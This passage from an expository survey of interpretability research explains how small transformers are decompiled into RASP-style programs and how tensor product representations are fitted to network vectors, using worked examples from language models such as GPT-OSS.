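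Khan and colleagues had a more encouraging result with Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained language model. Their best agent correctly explained eight of the ten components in a circuit for adding three numbers. However, other researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so the agent might have remembered parts of it. That analysis is also a less certain standard for checking explanations than the program behind a compiled network.

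Built networks are also limited to tasks that somebody can write a program for. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and its networks averaged 50% accuracy, while ordinary training of the same design reached 97%. For a task like this, researchers have no equally accurate program to compile, so they can't use a compiled network to check their account of the trained one.

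## Turning trained transformers into short programs

Tracr produces a transformer from a program. The reverse is harder, because ordinary training starts from random weights and there may be no program to recover. Early attempts used simpler networks, and some later ones altered the transformer before training it.

In the 1990s, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep updating a hidden vector. They divided the space of hidden vectors into regions that served as states, and recorded how each token moved the network between them. They then merged states that gave the same results on all further input. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, who later designed RASP, introduced an algorithm that runs the network on chosen strings, builds an automaton that fits the outputs, and revises it after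 finding a string that the network and automaton classify differently. If a finite automaton can recognise a set of strings, there is only one smallest automaton that does so. Two networks that accept the same strings should therefore yield the same automaton even if they work differently inside, so the automaton shows which function a network computes but not which algorithm it uses.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes a transformer whose parts are restricted so that, after ordinary gradient-based training, a converter can turn it into a readable program. For example, each feed-forward layer reads only two variables, so the converter can list all their possible values in a lookup table. The program describes the restricted network correctly by design, but it doesn't show what an unrestricted transformer would have learned.

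In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extract programs from small, standard transformers trained in the usual way. They wanted to test a conjecture about length generalization, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Hattie Zhou and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. Later work tied the conjecture to C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. This research established which programs a transformer could run, but nobody had shown that the networks that generalized actually ran them.

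### Four operations

The programs are in a dialect called D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. Each program starts with two variables. At every position in the input, one records which token is there and the other records the position's number. Both use a list with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Four operations build on these variables:

- **Select** scores pairs of positions. It takes two variables, q and k, and a table of numbers A. The score that position i gives to position s is q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where s is i itself or an earlier position. If both lists contain a single 1, this formula just reads one entry from the table.
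- **Aggregate** adds up one or more sets of scores, then averages another variable with weights based on the totals, as attention does.
- **Element-wise operations** apply some function at each position separately, as a transformer's hidden units do.
- **Project** multiplies a variable by a table to get a score for every possible next token. The prediction depends on the sum of these scores.

In the original RASP, as Lindner and colleagues explain, select applies a yes-or-no test to each pair of positions. D-RASP uses graded scores because real attention does. Huang and colleagues prove that if D-RASP programs round their results, use no position numbers and allow only certain values in their tables, they define exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs.

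### An exact program with sixteen million lines

Layer norm, the part of a transformer that rescales a vector before the next component uses it, does not fit these operations. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor changes with the input, so the operation isn't linear. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor with negligible effect on the network's outputs. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned trained language models to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance.

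Under this assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that every transformer with GPT-2's design has a D-RASP program that computes the same function, and show how to calculate the program from the weights. The theorem also covers intermediate states, because at every layer a fixed linear formula recovers the network's residual stream from the program's variables.

The construction gives each path through the network its own variable. In a network with one layer and one attention head, the head's scores depend on tokens and positions, so the program needs four select lines: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Two aggregate lines average the tokens and the positions. One line represents the hidden units, five project the resulting variables onto the output, and one makes the prediction. The program has 13 lines in total.

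Deeper networks have far more paths. If each layer has four heads and every variable has its own element-wise operation, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so a four-layer network goes from two variables to 20,000. In its last layer, each head needs a select line for every pairing of 2,000 variables, so the four heads account for 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

Such a program is only the network's arithmetic in different notation, and a random network that satisfied the assumption would have one too. The theorem is useful because it gives a starting program whose variables have known meanings, such as "the average of the tokens this head attends to".

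### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection. A closed gate replaces the connection's value with a constant that is the same at every position and for every input. Training adjusts the gates and these constants together, along with the constants for the layer norms. It penalises open gates and differences between the output probabilities of the pruned and original networks.

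The method avoids writing out all sixteen million lines by pruning in three stages. It first prunes connections between whole components, then separates what remains into paths and prunes those, and finally prunes individual select operations. During the second stage, it also tries to split each element-wise operation into functions of a single variable, which are easier to understand.

The next step is to replace the remaining numbers with named operations from a library. For select, the library includes "the same token", "the position just before" and "every third position". Its element-wise operations include leaving a variable unchanged, or setting its largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. When no table in the library works well enough, further training pushes the entries of the learned table towards zero and whole numbers. When no element-wise function works, the researchers examine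 which inputs lead to which outputs.

They measure the result by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the original network make the same predictions. They count decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, and choose the shortest program that qualifies. This threshold is stricter for tasks with long answers, because one differing token makes the whole input a mismatch. If errors were independent across tokens, 90% match accuracy on 100-token answers would mean that about one token in a thousand differs.

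### Two programs, line by line

The four-layer network with the sixteen-million-line program finds the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning cuts its program to three lines. The first line takes an equally weighted average of all the tokens so far. For the input "obro", with a marker at each end, this average is one third for o and one sixth for each of b, r and the two markers. The second line uses these fractions as scores, ignoring the markers, and the third predicts the token with the highest score, o. A one-layer network trained on the same task gives the same program.

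The program for copying a sequence is seven lines long. For example, the network receives a start marker, the tokens 1, 3, 4 and 2, and a separator, and must produce 1, 3, 4, 2 and an end marker. No token appears twice in the sequence to be copied.

1. Select, for each position, the position just before it.
2. Aggregate the tokens there, so that each position also stores the previous token.
3. Select the position whose stored token equals the current token. At the separator, look for the start marker instead.
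4. Aggregate the tokens at the selected position.
5. Project the result onto the output, ignoring markers.
6. Add a small fixed preference for the end marker.
7. Predict the token with the highest score.

Suppose the network has just produced 3. Line 3 finds the earlier position that stores 3 as its previous token. The token there is 4, so 4 comes next.

| Current token | Token retrieved by line 4 | Prediction |
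|---|---|---|
| Separator | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Separator | End marker |

In the last row, line 5 ignores the separator, and the fixed preference from line 6 decides the prediction. The rule would fail if 3 appeared twice in the original sequence, because line 3 would then select two positions. This pattern of two attention steps is called an induction head, which earlier researchers had found in language models. It is also the program theorists had expected for this task.

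Other programs are less familiar. The trained network sorts by repeatedly finding the next number up, whereas the compiled sorting program counts smaller numbers. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the network first outputs 4, then attends most strongly to 9, the smallest number above 4. When no larger number exists, its attention spreads out, and an element-wise operation turns this into a prediction of the end marker.

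A network that checks brackets nested up to four deep averages all the symbols so far instead of keeping a stack. The average gives the fractions of the symbols that are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. There is always exactly one start marker, so its fraction is one divided by the number of symbols. The network allows another opening bracket only if the opening fraction minus the closing fraction is less than four times the start marker's fraction. After four opening brackets, the opening fraction is 4/5, the closing fraction is 0 and the start marker's fraction is 1/5. Both sides of the comparison equal 4/5, so the network doesn't allow a fifth opening bracket.

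### Which networks gave short programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many designs and kept the network that did best on long inputs, and sometimes they kept others for comparison.

Networks generalized to long inputs on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and the method produced programs for all eight. These tasks were finding the most frequent letter, finding the more frequent bit in one sequence, finding it in each of three interleaved sequences, sorting, counting from one number to another, and three kinds of copying. The method failed on copying with repeats, binary addition, and deciding whether the number of ones is even. The addition network got only 50% of sums right even at the lengths used in training, so it had no complete algorithm to recover.

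The researchers also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. The network had to predict which symbols could come next at each point in a string. It generalized on 14 of the languages, and nine of those yielded programs. The three on which it did not generalize yielded none. Three of the nine languages that yielded programs are very easy, because the allowed next symbols depend at most on the current symbol and the program needs no attention.

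A four-layer network trained to copy sequences backwards got 99.6% of the longest inputs right and could be decompiled, while a two-layer network trained on the same task got none of them right and could not be decompiled. Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers that generalize to longer inputs often run simple RASP programs, and that those that don't generalize rely on more tangled computations.

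Erratic behavior on long inputs explains some of the failures to decompile, but not all of them. The program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, where a network that fails to generalize may make erratic errors. No short program could reproduce those errors, even if the network ran one on shorter inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation with six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor on the longest inputs. When the program had to match only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable. For the other three, replacing the layer norms still reduced the match to nearly zero.

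The researchers also trained ten networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed.

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The same, three interleaved sequences | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
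| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Generalization and decompilation strongly tend to go together in these small networks, but at least six of the 80 are exceptions. Two networks for the interleaved task and at least one for backward copying yielded programs but did not generalize. Three that copied sequences without repeated pairs generalized but did not yield programs.

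### What a failure shows

Huang and colleagues don't claim that their method works on every network. They argue that we shouldn't expect a short program from a network that fails on longer inputs, so they regard the method's failures on such networks as a finding about transformers rather than a fault in the method.

That answer does not cover the five languages on which networks generalized but yielded no program. One of these consists of brackets nested up to three deep. The method found programs for depths of two, four and twelve, all based on comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a short program for depth three must exist. The depth-three network was correct on all test strings, but the method failed when it replaced the layer norms. This network may use another procedure, or it may use the same one with a division by the standard deviation, which D-RASP has no simple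 way to express.

Most of the method's failures occur at this step. In the main results, Huang and colleagues count a network as decompilable if its output still matches the original's after they replace the layer norms, which is not quite the same as having a short, readable program. They reply that the assumption that layer norms can be replaced tends to hold for networks that generalize, and that most networks that violate it remain dense when pruned with their original layer norms. However, one checkpoint from a network learning to copy was already 99% accurate on inputs of 51 to 100 tokens but not decompilable.

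One failure, on a language that C-RASP cannot express, fits the theory better than the network's accuracy does. The language consists of strings of 0, 1 and 2 that contain at least one 0 and have only 2s, if anything, after the last 0. The network still scored 100% at all lengths, which the researchers suspect is because they did not design especially hard test strings.

### How much a short program explains

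The length of a program in lines can be misleading, because one line may contain a large table or a complicated function. The sorting program has five lines, but one of them uses a learned table with more than 150 rows and columns. In the published programs, only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the element-wise operations come from the library. People have to interpret the rest from plots.

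A program extracted from a trained transformer can leave out how a step works. One program, for strings of an even number of a's, retrieves the position of the start marker, passes this and the current position to an element-wise operation, and uses the result to determine whether the string may end. The only difficult step is distinguishing even distances from odd ones, and plots show that the element-wise operation does this but don't explain how it does so.

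The library also contains only operations the researchers thought to include, so a network whose operations resemble familiar ones gets a neater program than one whose operations are equally simple but unfamiliar. Substituting library operations can also change behaviour. The substitutions reduced match accuracy from 92% to 80% for one network on the interleaved task, and from 94% to 86% for one counting network, below the researchers' threshold. Averaged over all the decompiled networks, however, match accuracy was 95% after this step, slightly higher than after the first round of pruning.

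Sometimes the substitutions make a program better at the task. The pruned copying network gets 93% of sequences right, while the program with library operations gets nearly all of them right. Such a program is an idealised version of the network, with some of its errors removed.

Different settings for the pruning penalty can also produce different programs. For 21 networks, Huang and colleagues compared all the pruning runs with over 90% match accuracy, a threshold they chose by what they call "common sense". For ten networks, every run gave the same program. For seven others, each run's set of connections either contained the published set or was contained in it. For the remaining four, this was not true of every run.

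### Evidence about the algorithm

Match accuracy compares outputs, so on its own it is evidence only about the function the network computes. The way Huang and colleagues obtain their programs gives better evidence about the algorithm. They calculate the first program from the weights, which fixes how its variables correspond to the network's states. They don't search for a map between the two, so the result that unrestricted maps fit every algorithm does not apply. They then prune information from inside the network and check that the output is preserved.

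The method can also distinguish networks that compute nearly the same function. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two stages of training, both after it had learned to copy sequences in which single tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens may not. To find its place in such a sequence, the network has to match the last two tokens. At step 3,300, it computed a separate set of scores for each token and added them, so that only a position matching both stood out. By the end of training, its hidden units combined three neighbouring tokens into a single item, and one select operation compared these items. Accuracy hardly changed between the two stages, so an automaton or a test of outputs would not have shown the difference.

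Some later steps weaken the connection with the original network. When the researchers split an element-wise operation, they replace the original hidden units with small new networks trained to reproduce the original's outputs. They also choose the constants for closed gates to preserve the output. A program could therefore match the original network partly because of these replacements. The more changes the simplification makes, the less the theorem about intermediate states guarantees for the final program.

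An interchange intervention would test the copying program more directly. In the sequence 1, 3, 4, 2, the position of 3 stores 1 as its previous token, and the position of 2 stores 4. The program predicts that swapping these two stored values in the original network would make it jump to 2 after producing 1, and then stop. No ordinary copying rule would give the output 1, 2 for this input. Match accuracy does not include such tests, but the programs make them easy to design because each aggregate line names the layer and head it came from.

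### Fitting a Python program to a circuit

Neel Somani's project *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026) produces a guarantee of agreement instead of a percentage. It starts from small circuits that OpenAI extracted from a transformer, such as one that closes quotation marks and one that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. It then proceeds in three steps:

1. Train a tiny network, the surrogate, to give exactly the same outputs as the circuit on every sequence in a limited set, typically of five to ten tokens from a small vocabulary.
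2. Search for a Python program built from common patterns such as counters, toggles and small state machines.
3. Use an automatic solver either to prove that the program and the surrogate agree on the whole set or to find a sequence on which they differ.

Somani says the resulting program "implements the same algorithm" as the circuit. The proof does not support this, because it compares the program with the surrogate, which was trained only on the circuit's inputs and outputs, not its intermediate results. If two circuits computed the four-bit function, one using the adjacent pairing and the other the alternate pairing, the same surrogate and the same Python program could match both.

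Even as a proof about the function, it covers only short sequences. The surrogate must match the circuit on every one of them, so one could also run the Python program on the same sequences and compare its answers directly with the circuit's. Somani acknowledges that the guarantee is bounded, that the circuits are very small and that the set of patterns is hand-made. A follow-up, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), adds checks on the circuit's internals, including whether particular connections are necessary. However, a connection can be necessary under more than one account of what it carries.

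Proofs about programs can cover long inputs as well as short ones. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) proposes using C-RASP programs as readable stand-ins for transformers. It translates them into a language that existing automatic checkers support, so the checkers can test whether two programs accept the same strings. The general problem is undecidable, so no method can answer every such question. A proof would apply to the transformer only where the program matches it, so with a 90% match the transformer could still violate the proven property.

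### Whole language models

Huang and colleagues decompiled networks that each learned a single task. In their conference slides, they say that a language model as a whole probably has no short RASP program. The model's training text covers grammar, facts and many kinds of problem, and a program that reproduced all of this would have to be long. Language models also store many kinds of information in overlapping, continuous directions, which a symbolic program would have to separate or approximate.

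Size is another obstacle. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its exact D-RASP program would have about 2 × 10¹⁷ variables by the counting rule used for the sixteen-million-line program. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all the variables, but it works only if most connections are unnecessary, which is more likely for one narrow task than for everything a language model does.

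The researchers think that language models may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. Their main evidence is induction heads, which resemble the copying program and occur in models trained on ordinary text. To extract such a subprogram, someone would first have to choose inputs that belong to the task, because pruning keeps only the parts of the model that matter for the inputs used. Even if the subprogram matched the model on those inputs, the model might use other mechanisms for the same task on other inputs.

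## Replacing a network's internal vectors with symbol structures

Even if no short program describes a language model as a whole, its internal vectors may encode symbols in an orderly way. Researchers can test this narrower claim by writing an equation that turns a structure of symbols into a vector. They then replace the network's vectors with the equation's and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

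### The binding problem

Many methods for reading a network's activations assume that each concept has its own vector, and that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). But a sum doesn't depend on order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector, as would 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". To distinguish them, a network has to represent which position each item occupies as well as which items are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

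A network could avoid the problem by using a separate vector for each combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. It would then need a vector for every word in every position, and nothing in the vectors would show that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object share a word. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar complaint about connectionist nodes, whose labels had parts although the nodes did not.

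### Fillers and roles

Tensor product representations, which Smolensky used to encode trees of symbols, build each structure from reusable vectors for fillers and roles. A filler is an item, such as the word "cats", and a role is its position, such as subject. The tensor product of a filler's vector f and a role's vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The sum of the tables for all the filler-role pairs encodes the whole structure.

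McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, add a step that converts the summed table into a vector of the size a network uses. It multiplies the table's entries by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, so the full formula is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

A small example encodes pairs of letters. Let each filler be a single number, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the roles be (2, 1) for first place and (1, 1) for second. Before the final step, the codes for CA and AC are

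CA: 3 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (7, 4)

AC: 1 × (2, 1) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 4)

The vectors differ even though the letters are the same. Recovering the letters from a vector is called unbinding. It uses one unbinding vector per role, whose dot product is 1 with its own role and 0 with any other. Here the unbinding vectors are (1, −1) for first place and (−1, 2) for second. Their dot products with (7, 4) are 7 − 4 = 3, which is C, and −7 + 8 = 1, which is A. Unbinding vectors exist whenever no role is a weighted sum of the others.

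Now suppose that W turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y) and that b is (1, 5). CA becomes (12, 8) and AC becomes (10, 6). A person would not recognize the letters in these numbers, but a network can easily reverse the final step. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a linear probe for the word in a given position does the same job as unbinding. They calculated such probes from a fitted equation, and the results largely matched those of probes trained in the usual way.

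The formula also limits which vectors are possible, because changing the first letter from B to C must have the same effect whatever the second letter is. In the example, BA is (9, 7), CA is (12, 8) and BC is (13, 7), so CC has to be (12, 8) − (9, 7) + (13, 7) = (16, 8). A network in general could give CC any vector, so a good fit to the formula is informative.

### Fitting the equation to a network

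McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced a method for testing whether a network's vectors have this form. The 2026 study extends the method and calls it DISCOVER. Its first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the list and compresses it into a single vector. The other half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from that vector. The researchers trained ten copies, all of which were perfect on new lists, and then analysed each in three steps:

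1. Choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about how the network labels positions.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. Give the equation's vectors to the original decoder, without any further training, and count how often the whole output is correct.

They tried five role schemes, shown here for the list Q, M, Z, C.

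| Role scheme | Roles of Q, M, Z and C | Accuracy on reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | First, second, third, fourth | Low |
| Position from the right | Fourth-to-last, third-to-last, second-to-last, last | Nearly as high as with both positions |
| Both positions (letters to the left, letters to the right) | (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) | At least 99.98% in every copy |
| Neighbouring letters | Start and M, Q and Z, M and C, Z and end | Lower than with both positions |
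| No positions | The same role for every letter | Low |

The difference between left and right makes sense, because a reversed list begins with the last letter. The third scheme's success doesn't show that the network records both positions. An equation can fit well even if its roles carry more information than the network's vectors do, because the fitting can cancel the effect of the extra distinctions.

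McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on three classes of network: plain layered networks, recurrent networks and transformers. The tasks were copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving it (taking letters alternately from the start and the end). An ordinary transformer keeps a separate vector for each letter, so it hardly has to bind anything. They therefore added a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder receives only the vector at the first position. With both-position roles, average accuracy was 97.3% for the bottleneck transformer on reversal and above 99% in the other eleven combinations of network and task.

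The number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain these results, because the both-position scheme did better every time with only 21 roles, compared with 729 for the neighbouring-letter scheme. As a further check, the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter. The scheme with no positions now fitted reasonably well.

A network's vectors may not fit any symbolic scheme. In the 2018 study, none of six schemes worked for a network that processed lists in both directions, though that network got only 83% of lists right. Structured roles described the vectors of four sentence-reading networks from that period barely better than a scheme that ignored word order.

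### Seven language models

A language model has no encoder that compresses its whole input into one vector, so McCoy and colleagues began with the vector at the period that ends a sentence, where information about the whole sentence can accumulate. They studied seven models with public weights, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, at five layers each.

To find out what the period vectors contain, they trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from a single vector. It reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. It usually got more than 85% of word lists exactly right, and more than half of a set of longer sentences with varied grammar. When they gave it vectors from the fitted equation instead, it was again perfect on the simple sentences and about as accurate as before on the lists.

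On the longer sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar. This was still true when the researchers trained new readers to produce grammatical parses instead of the original sentence. The symbol structure at a period therefore seems closer to a numbered list of words than to a syntax tree.

As with probing, the language model may not use the information that the reader extracts. The equation also leaves part of each vector unexplained. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to the period vectors of three language models, using simple sentences, and report only that it accounted for more than 60% of the variation. The unexplained part may not matter for a given task. In their small recurrent networks, the equation accounted for 94% of the variation, and the decoders still gave the right output 99.97% of the time.

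### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

For a test of what a language model itself uses, McCoy and colleagues turned to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it six tasks in four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** evaluate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choose the conclusion that follows from two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters".
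- **Code:** give the output of a short Python program that defines two functions and two lists, then applies one of the functions to one of the lists.
- **Grammar:** make a sentence passive, put it in the present tense, or turn it into a question.

GPT-OSS got 76% of the logic problems right, 94% of the passives, and more than 96% on each of the other tasks. The researchers then replaced its vectors for the task's input with the equation's vectors at all 25 layers, so the model had to produce its answer from those. They kept the model's own vectors only for the fixed instructions and worked examples.

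The most successful role scheme assumes that each token's vector describes that token and all earlier ones. Each role combines two positions in the structure of the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as represented at the verb". With this scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's original accuracy on every task. Schemes in which each vector described only its own token did worse, as did schemes that used only word order or no order.

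The best scheme had more roles than the word-order scheme on five of the six tasks, which could have given it an advantage. But on the logic problems it had fewer (1,772 against 1,956) and still did better. On the grammar tasks, the word-order scheme was almost as accurate, so those results alone are weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

### Moving a word to another role

If a vector is a sum of filler–role pairs, replacing one pair with another should change only the corresponding part of what the vector represents. In the letter example, subtracting the term for C in first place from (12, 8) and adding the term for B in first place gives (9, 7), the vector for BA. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) first edited a network's vectors in this way in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. The edit is calculated from the fitted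 equation, whereas an interchange intervention copies activations from a run on another input.

McCoy and colleagues found that such edits worked almost perfectly in the small list networks. In GPT-OSS, they tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the predicted new answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits replaced a filler. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Other edits kept the filler and changed its role.

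| Change of role | Success |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

Moving "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" made the model answer as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When moving a relative clause required its verb to change from singular to plural, the model usually changed it.

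When the researchers edited only the word's own vectors, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less well. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over the later tokens too.

Since the word-order scheme had fitted the grammar tasks nearly as well, these edits might simply have moved words to different numbered places. The researchers tested this with pairs of edits that make the same move in word order but different moves in grammar. Both of the following edits take "popular" from fifth place to eighth:

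- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

If only word order mattered, an edit designed for one sentence would also work on the other. Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were designed for. When used on the other sentence, they succeeded at most 7% of the time in twelve of sixteen comparisons, and between 38% and 61% of the time in the remaining four, which all involved relative clauses. The model's vectors therefore represent grammatical position, but word order also seems to contribute in some sentences.

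### Pairs that the equation has never met

Successful edits show that the model uses the separate terms of the sum, but not that each term combines a reusable filler with a reusable role. A network with unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object would respond to the same edits, because one could subtract the first vector and add the second.

A study of a game-playing transformer shows why evidence other than edits is necessary. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) analysed a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that the model's vectors encode the state of the board. Ordinary linear probes read the board using 192 separate directions, one for each possible content (own piece, opponent's piece or empty) of each of the 64 squares. Lee and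 colleagues used a probe that builds these directions from shared parts, with squares as roles and contents as fillers. It matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with only 58% as many parameters. Edits based on the two kinds of probe changed the model's predictions of legal moves about equally well. The edits therefore give no reason to prefer shared parts to separate directions, though the smaller number of parameters does.

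McCoy and colleagues tested whether the networks' vectors had shared parts by leaving some pairs out when they fitted the equation. For the list networks, they left out every example with A in first place, every example with B in second place, and so on. The networks had been trained on these combinations. If a network uses the same vector for A everywhere, and the same vector for first place whatever the letter, the equation can predict the vector for A in first place from other examples. It can't do this if the network has an unrelated vector for each pair.

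A method can sometimes succeed even without shared parts. In the list A, M, C, D, Q, W, the letters A, C and D form unfamiliar pairs with their positions. Given the positions of M, Q and W and the identities of the other three letters, a method can place those three at random and be right one time in six. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

The equation beat this baseline for every small network except the ordinary transformer trained on interleaving. It also beat the baseline for the period vectors of all seven language models, apart from some first layers, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

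These results often depended on a penalty that favors using fewer dimensions for the filler and role vectors. Without it, the equation can be flexible enough to learn a separate vector for each pair. In three of the language models, accuracy on examples with five unfamiliar pairs was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The figures below are for GPT-OSS on examples with two unfamiliar pairs, where the baseline is 50%. The researchers used these same examples to choose the penalty's strength.

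| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Logic | 79% | 94% |
| Code | 93% | 100% |
| Each of the three grammar tasks | 100% | 100% |

The penalty might create the regularity that the test is supposed to find, so McCoy and colleagues checked the method on two networks whose encoders they had built themselves. One encoder used a tensor product representation, and the other used a random, unrelated vector for each pair. The equation matched both networks well when it had been fitted to all the pairs. On pairs left out of the fitting, it succeeded for the first network and failed completely for the second. Success on new pairs is therefore strong evidence of shared parts, whereas a good fit to familiar pairs is only weak evidence. The evidence for arithmetic in GPT-OSS does not include success on new pairs.

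The test measures how the vectors are structured, but a network can have well-structured vectors and still be unable to handle new combinations. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop orderly vectors only for the combinations that appear in training. If so, their results do not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for systematicity, which was about what a system can understand.

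### From representation to procedure

DISCOVER replaces the whole process that produces a vector with one equation, so it can't reveal the steps of that process. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks compute tensor products. They compare their work to describing the structure of a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. They leave open how networks produce these vectors and how later parts of the network process them. The form of the encoding is also not fully settled, because the equation can imitate several other schemes for combining fillers and roles.

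For example, knowing that a vector holds four bits in four places would not be enough to distinguish the adjacent pairing from the alternate one. The results are also compatible with Smolensky's claim that a network can turn one symbol structure into another without symbolic steps in between.

The arithmetic experiment has the same limit, because it doesn't show which intermediate results GPT-OSS normally uses. The equation builds each vector by adding a separate term for each digit. Such a sum can't equal the product of two digits in every case, so the equation's vectors don't contain the result of the multiplication. GPT-OSS still answers almost as well from these vectors as from its own, so it must be able to multiply, or do something equivalent, while it produces the answer. Its own vectors may already contain the product, in which case the equation leaves it out.

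McCoy and colleagues nevertheless take a position on the wider dispute. They reject eliminativism, the view that the success of networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of thought. They also reject implementationalism, the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one exactly. They favour what they call limitivism, which goes back to Smolensky's work in 1988. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, such as unlimited training or size, but in practice implement them only approximately.

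McCoy and colleagues cite two results in support. The first, that edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90.3% of the time, is weak evidence, because an edit can also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the equation imperfectly. The second is more striking. The reader of period vectors reconstructed 71% of the longer sentences from vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the equation's versions of them. They infer that the model's vectors have a symbolic structure blurred by noise, and that the equation provides a clean copy. The reader was trained only on the model's own vectors, so the structure must be present in them in some form. But what the equation removes is noise only for repeating the sentence, and the language model may use it for something else.

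### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use Marr's levels to propose different roles for symbolic and neural accounts of the human mind. People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences they have never heard and learn from few examples. Cognitive scientists have long treated these abilities as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols, but neural networks now show similar abilities. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such behaviour no longer supports a symbolic account of the process over a neural one.

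Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. The networks with these abilities learned from language, code and mathematics, which are products of symbolic systems. A symbolic description may therefore be correct at the computational level, as an account of the problem, while the process that solves the problem only approximates it. Similarly, Bayes' rule can define the best answer to an inference problem, or it can be a procedure that someone actually follows. Griffiths and colleagues also point out that both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere with judging whether an argument is valid, which a purely logical procedure would not do.

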